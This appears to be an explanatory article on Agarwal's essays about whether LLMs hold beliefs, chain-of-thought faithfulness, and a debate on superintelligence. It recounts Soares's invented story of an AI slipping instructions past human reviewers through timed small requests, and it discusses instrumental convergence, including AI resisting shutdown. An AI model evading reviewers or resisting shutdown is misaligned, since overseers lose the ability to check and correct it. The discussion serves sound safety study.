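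The evidence on Claude Opus is weaker still, because Lewis ran out of credits after 24 games. Lewis reported that Opus did worse than chance on vandalism and Sonnet did worse than chance on spying, and called a couple of such differences significant. But with 13 kinds of violation and several models, one or two bad results could be due to luck. The Claude runs also used Inspect's multiple-choice system, so their scores are not exactly comparable with those in the 2023 paper. Lewis did not test Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released the day after the tests were finished.

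## Views on machine belief, deception and superintelligence

On 6 November 2024, Agarwal published an essay on whether LLMs have beliefs, following a two-hour discussion with Max Heitmann and Miles Kodama. Heitmann co-founded Aether, a new AI safety group that was organising such discussions because it saw deception as a big risk from future AI systems. Lying means saying something you do not believe, so it is hard to tell whether a system is lying without some idea of what it believes. Agarwal wrote partly to clarify their own thinking, and admitted they were still confused about what counts as a belief.

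### Three definitions and the Eiffel Tower

Heitmann proposed three definitions of belief. Under the first, a system believes a statement if it contains an explicit representation that the statement is true. Under the second, called dispositionalism, it believes the statement if it behaves as a believer would. Under the third, it believes the statement if attributing the belief to it gives the best predictive explanation of the system. Agarwal asked whether three things believe the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris": the tower itself, an LLM, and an LLM agent, which can take actions as well as produce text.

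The tower carries the information, since its location makes the sentence true, but Agarwal thought it obvious that a tower has no beliefs. All three definitions can support this conclusion. Nothing in the tower represents the sentence, and engineering predicts the tower's behaviour better than psychology does. Heitmann's wording of the behavioural definition only requires behaviour "consistent with" believing, and standing still is consistent with believing anything. To exclude the tower, the definition must also cover what a system would do in other circumstances.

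The agent was also an easy case, and all three participants agreed that it has the belief. If someone asks it to book a trip to the Eiffel Tower and it books travel and a hotel in Paris, it is acting on the information.

They disagreed about the LLM. Heitmann held that it has no beliefs because it cannot act on what it encodes. Agarwal thought that correctly completing a sentence about the tower's city showed "some kind of beliefs". A commenter who seems to have been at the discussion questioned both positions, arguing that someone with full-body paralysis still has beliefs they cannot act on, so it may be enough that the LLM would act on the information if it could. The commenter added that completing one sentence is weak evidence of that, and that it would be better to show that the model relies on the fact when it reasons.

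Agarwal replied that completing the sentence is a good predictor of whether the same LLM will book flights to Paris once it is turned into an agent. This is a strong reply because the software that turns an LLM into an agent mostly adds tools and a way to use them repeatedly. If the agent knows where the tower is, the LLM probably knew already.

Later research gives Agarwal some support. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) looked for representations of truth using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In large models, these representations distinguished true statements from false ones well. Shifting the activity along the directions the probes had found reliably changed the models' later behaviour, so the models were using the information as well as storing it. However, the represented beliefs were only moderately coherent.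 Goldstein and Levinstein had earlier argued that LLMs meet the conditions for representing the world, but found the evidence about their dispositions to act "not decisive".

The predictive definition is also testable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a single hidden number, such as the probability that a patient has kidney disease, and tests whether that number is enough to reconstruct the model's answers to a range of related questions. If no single number fits the answers, attributing a belief explains little. The test covers medical screening, the bluffing game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the strength of a belief from its stability, since a model may strongly support a claim in one context and abandon it in another.

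In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines a "quasi-belief" as a state a system has whenever its behaviour can be interpreted as believing something. The term leaves open whether the system really believes it. On this definition, the LLM and the agent can both quasi-believe that the tower is in Paris, and researchers can study what follows from that without settling whether Heitmann or Agarwal was right. Chalmers was still using the term in a talk in May 2026.

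Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objected that the standard is too low. Even ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them. Chalmers requires a core of consistent behaviour, and ELIZA's is very thin, because its questions lead nowhere and users' answers never change what it is trying to find out. But this still leaves only a difference of degree between ELIZA and an LLM, which Congdon felt was a difference in kind.

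The essay also discussed how the beliefs of a whole system relate to those of its parts. Everyone in a company may privately expect a project to fail while the company carries on as if it will succeed. Also, if one part of a system believes A and another believes that A implies B, only the whole can conclude B. This matters for agents, which often combine several models with stores of notes, because inspecting each part separately could miss a belief that appears only when the parts work together.

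### Beliefs and deception

Agarwal went into the discussion inclined to think that it makes no difference whether an AI has beliefs. They had recently heard an argument for this view from CGP Grey, who makes educational videos, and quoted it at length in *AI as a powerful meme, via CGP Grey*. Grey thinks biological weapons are a better comparison for AI than nuclear weapons, because they can escape and then develop in ways their makers never expected, whereas a bomb is a tool that stays where people put it. He argues that nobody asks whether smallpox is thinking because the answer would not change what it does. Grey also compared AI to memes, ideas that compete for people's attention and succeed by spreading well, whether or not they are true. On this view, AI systems that are good at surviving and reproducing will become more common without anyone intending it.

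A commenter on that post argued that the evolutionary comparison is overplayed, because computers copy code far more reliably than cells copy genes and because simulating evolution would take too much computing power to be a practical way to build AI. Agarwal answered that Grey meant the incentives society puts on AI models, rather than the training of any one model. For example, if flattering chatbots keep more customers, companies will tend to build more of them. The commenter accepted the distinction but thought such incentives were a weak predictor of how things will turn out.

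The commenter on the belief essay objected that it does matter whether an AI has real goals and beliefs, because fighting an intelligent adversary is different from fighting a fire, even though fire also "wants" to spread in a loose sense. Agarwal largely agreed, replying that the question matters for some threats and not for others. The commenter also thought that Grey's view fitted the predictive definition better than the behavioural one Agarwal had linked it to. Agarwal said they did not understand the difference between the two definitions and edited the essay to say so. A thermostat illustrates the difference. Saying that it believes the room is cold may be a convenient way to predict what it will do, but it does almost nothing else that a believer would do.

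Agarwal's main reason for doubting that inspecting beliefs would catch all deception came from *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), which the AI safety researcher Nate Soares posted under the name So8res. Soares argued that an AI deceives people because deceiving them would in fact help it reach its objectives, and a system good at exploiting useful facts will tend to exploit this one. Deception would still help the AI after the thoughts that look deceptive were removed.

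Soares illustrated this with an invented story, which he called fanciful. An AI sends instructions to a biology lab, and its training has taught it to shut down any thought about getting round its human operators. It notices that long instructions cause delays. People are reviewing them, but the AI cannot think about that, so it treats the delays as an unexplained fault. When its investigations keep stalling, it uses a general technique that has worked before and translates the problem into an abstract network, as it might for a strategy game. The solution is to send a dozen small requests first and then the long one on a particular weekday, which gets the instructions past the reviewers without any single step looking deceptive. Training the AI never to look at a problem from another angle would prevent this, but would also severely limit its abilities.

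Agarwal concluded that inspecting such a system would reveal no conflict between its true beliefs and its stated ones. This goes further than the story in *Deep Deceptiveness*, where the abstract network includes points that represent the operators and numbers for how carefully each one checks the AI's work. The deception detector was never trained to recognise information in this form, but a better tool might find it. Soares said such a solution was possible but would take a much deeper understanding of the AI's mind than people expected. His other solution was to make sure that deception would not help the AI.

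A reply, *Thoughts on solving deep deception*, suggested giving the AI a goal of not deceiving people. The AI in the story can work out that it is misleading its operators, so that goal would give it a reason to check. The difficulty is giving it the goal. Soares had already remarked, in an exchange about training AI systems to report their own reasoning, that making an AI care deeply about anything is tricky.

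Agarwal described Soares's argument as a special case of Grey's. In both, the danger does not come from any particular deceptive thought, but the mechanisms differ. Grey's requires only selection among many systems, none of which has to plan. Soares's AI is a capable planner that finds a way around an obstacle, so it resembles the commenter's adversary much more than smallpox.

Agarwal still thought studying beliefs was worthwhile because it should make "explicit deception" less likely. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), for example, establishes what a model believes by checking that its answers agree across related questions, so it can measure when the model says something else. Larger models passed these consistency checks more often, so the method should be easier to apply to them. The method would detect a model that believes the tower is in Paris but says Rome, though probably not the AI in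 Soares's story.

### Written reasoning as evidence of belief

Many LLMs write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Agarwal gave two reasons for doubting that it reveals what a model believes. One was an analogy with people, whose stated beliefs often differ from those that drive their behaviour. Agarwal's example, from the book *The Elephant in the Brain*, was that Americans spend heavily on healthcare for relatives to show that they care, rather than because it improves their relatives' health.

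The analogy proves little about machines, but direct evidence supports the same conclusion. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes work by Turpin and colleagues in which models' reasoning sometimes justified an answer they had already reached. In August 2026, *Position* (2026) warned that a chain of thought is still not guaranteed to reflect how a model decides. One test is to change the factor given as decisive in the model's explanation and see whether its answer changes accordingly. If the explanation gives an applicant's income as the reason for rejecting a loan, but the model still rejects the loan after the income is doubled, income was probably not the reason.

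Agarwal's other reason was research they only half remembered, in which written reasoning seemed to help medium-sized LLMs but not small or large ones. One proposed explanation was that small models cannot use written reasoning, while large ones think in ways so alien that human language does not help them.

The source may have been Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, though this is a guess. They found that after-the-fact reasoning often became more common as models became more capable. This finding concerns whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, but the two questions are easy to confuse. A common test of faithfulness is whether a model gives the same answer without its written reasoning. A model that can add two small numbers without writing out its reasoning will fail this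 test because the sum is easy. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found the same decline in faithfulness with size in the Llama 2 models, but the unfaithfulness scores closely tracked accuracy, and the paper questioned whether they measured faithfulness at all.

Agarwal's second reason is weaker for some newer models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested whether models' answers depended on the individual steps they wrote. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74–88% of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were necessary on the sixth, a set of medical questions. The figure was below 18% for general-purpose models, so his reason still has some force for them. A model's written steps can also be less faithful in its reasoning mode than in its ordinary mode, as Grok-4's were when it judged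 the sentiment of reviews.

Model size is also a poor guide to faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared 12 reasoning models and found that size accounted for only about 7% of the variation. Two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%, and the best model of any size scored 89.9%. The models come from different developers, which could hide a trend within one family, but the results do not suggest that large models in general have outgrown human language. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence of how some models reach their answers than Agarwal allowed in 2024. It can still leave out something that mattered, because a step can be necessary to an answer without being the whole reason for it.

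### Optimisers and explorers

Agarwal also reviewed a debate between Liron Shapira and Kenneth Stanley about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Stanley led OpenAI's open-endedness team from 2020 to 2022. Shapira released the debate on the podcast Doom Debates on 6 January 2025, under the title *Debate with a former OpenAI Research Team Lead* (Shapira, 2025).

Shapira expects a superintelligence to be a powerful optimiser that chooses a goal and finds the most effective way to reach it. Stanley expects it to be open-ended. An open-ended process has no destination and moves towards whatever looks interesting, collecting "stepping stones" that make further discoveries possible. His two main examples are evolution and civilisation. He calls survival a constraint on every organism rather than evolution's objective, because the first cell had already achieved it.

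The clearest disagreement was over a thought experiment set in 1844, about a century before ENIAC, an early electronic computer that used vacuum tubes. Stanley said that anyone who set out to build a computer then would fail, because it required vacuum tubes, which came from people exploring interesting effects with no computer in mind. Shapira thought this showed only a lack of intelligence. By Agarwal's account, Shapira believed a superintelligence in the early 1800s could have skipped vacuum tubes and built a modern electronic computer at the first attempt. Stanley replied that even a superintelligence would have to form hypotheses and test them.

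The history gives some support to both. Telegraph engineers were already using electrical relays in the 1840s, and Konrad Zuse built a programmable computer from relays in 1941, so a brilliant inventor in 1844 might have managed to build a slow computer without vacuum tubes. But a modern computer depends on properties of semiconductors that nobody had measured by then, and it is hard to see how the inventor could have worked them out by intelligence alone.

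Agarwal criticised both speakers, and thought most of Stanley's claims were unjustified and that he never made clear how seeking what is interesting differs from having another kind of objective. When Stanley said that being interesting is what matters in evolution, Agarwal asked, "Interesting to who??" They found Shapira's view of intelligence simplistic because it assumed a "Godly foresight" that makes experiments unnecessary. They also complained that Shapira twice changed the subject just after Stanley had finally made a concrete claim.

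Agarwal had no fixed view of what superintelligence would be like, but was persuaded by instrumental convergence. This is the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, because these help with almost any goal. Agarwal presumed that an open-ended superintelligence would do the same to keep exploring. They expected superintelligence to greatly widen the range of possible futures, and had no intuition about how to weigh the good outcomes against the bad.

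Agarwal has no known later statement on superintelligence, so these views date from the review. In *Will AI actually destroy humanity*, Shapira (2026) was still arguing in June 2026 that "godlike" superintelligence was coming soon, and Stanley argued for stepping stones again in *The Trap of the Objective* (2025). Stanley had said in the debate that concern about the risks was a big reason he had stopped doing machine learning research. But by July 2025 he was a senior vice president at Lila Sciences, in charge of open-endedness, according to The Orthogonal Bet's *Kenneth Stanley on the Disruptive Power of Open-Endedness* (2025).

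Stanley rejected instrumental convergence in the debate. He argued that a superintelligence would have many interests, so taking an extreme action for one of them, such as enslaving humanity to reach Pluto, would sacrifice too much of the rest. This is a reasonable argument against single-mindedness, but it does not address Agarwal's two examples. If the system had 100 equally valuable interests, sacrificing the others for one would lose 99, but being switched off would lose all 100, so having many interests makes shutdown worse. Extra energy or computing power would help with most of the 100 at once.

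The argument has some force if resisting shutdown would mean a costly conflict, or if the system finds people interesting enough to keep around. Stanley might also say that a true explorer does not plan far enough ahead to protect itself. But his own account of evolution makes survival a constraint on everything that lasts, and the explorers that remain will be those that happened to avoid being switched off. Grey's argument about smallpox and memes supports the same conclusion without assuming any planning.

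Stanley called open-endedness "a different kind of danger" and tentatively suggested that people should have to approve a superintelligence's biggest decisions. Agarwal gave the example of a system that would need permission to use half of all available resources for an enormous particle accelerator. This requirement protects people only if the system complies when they refuse.
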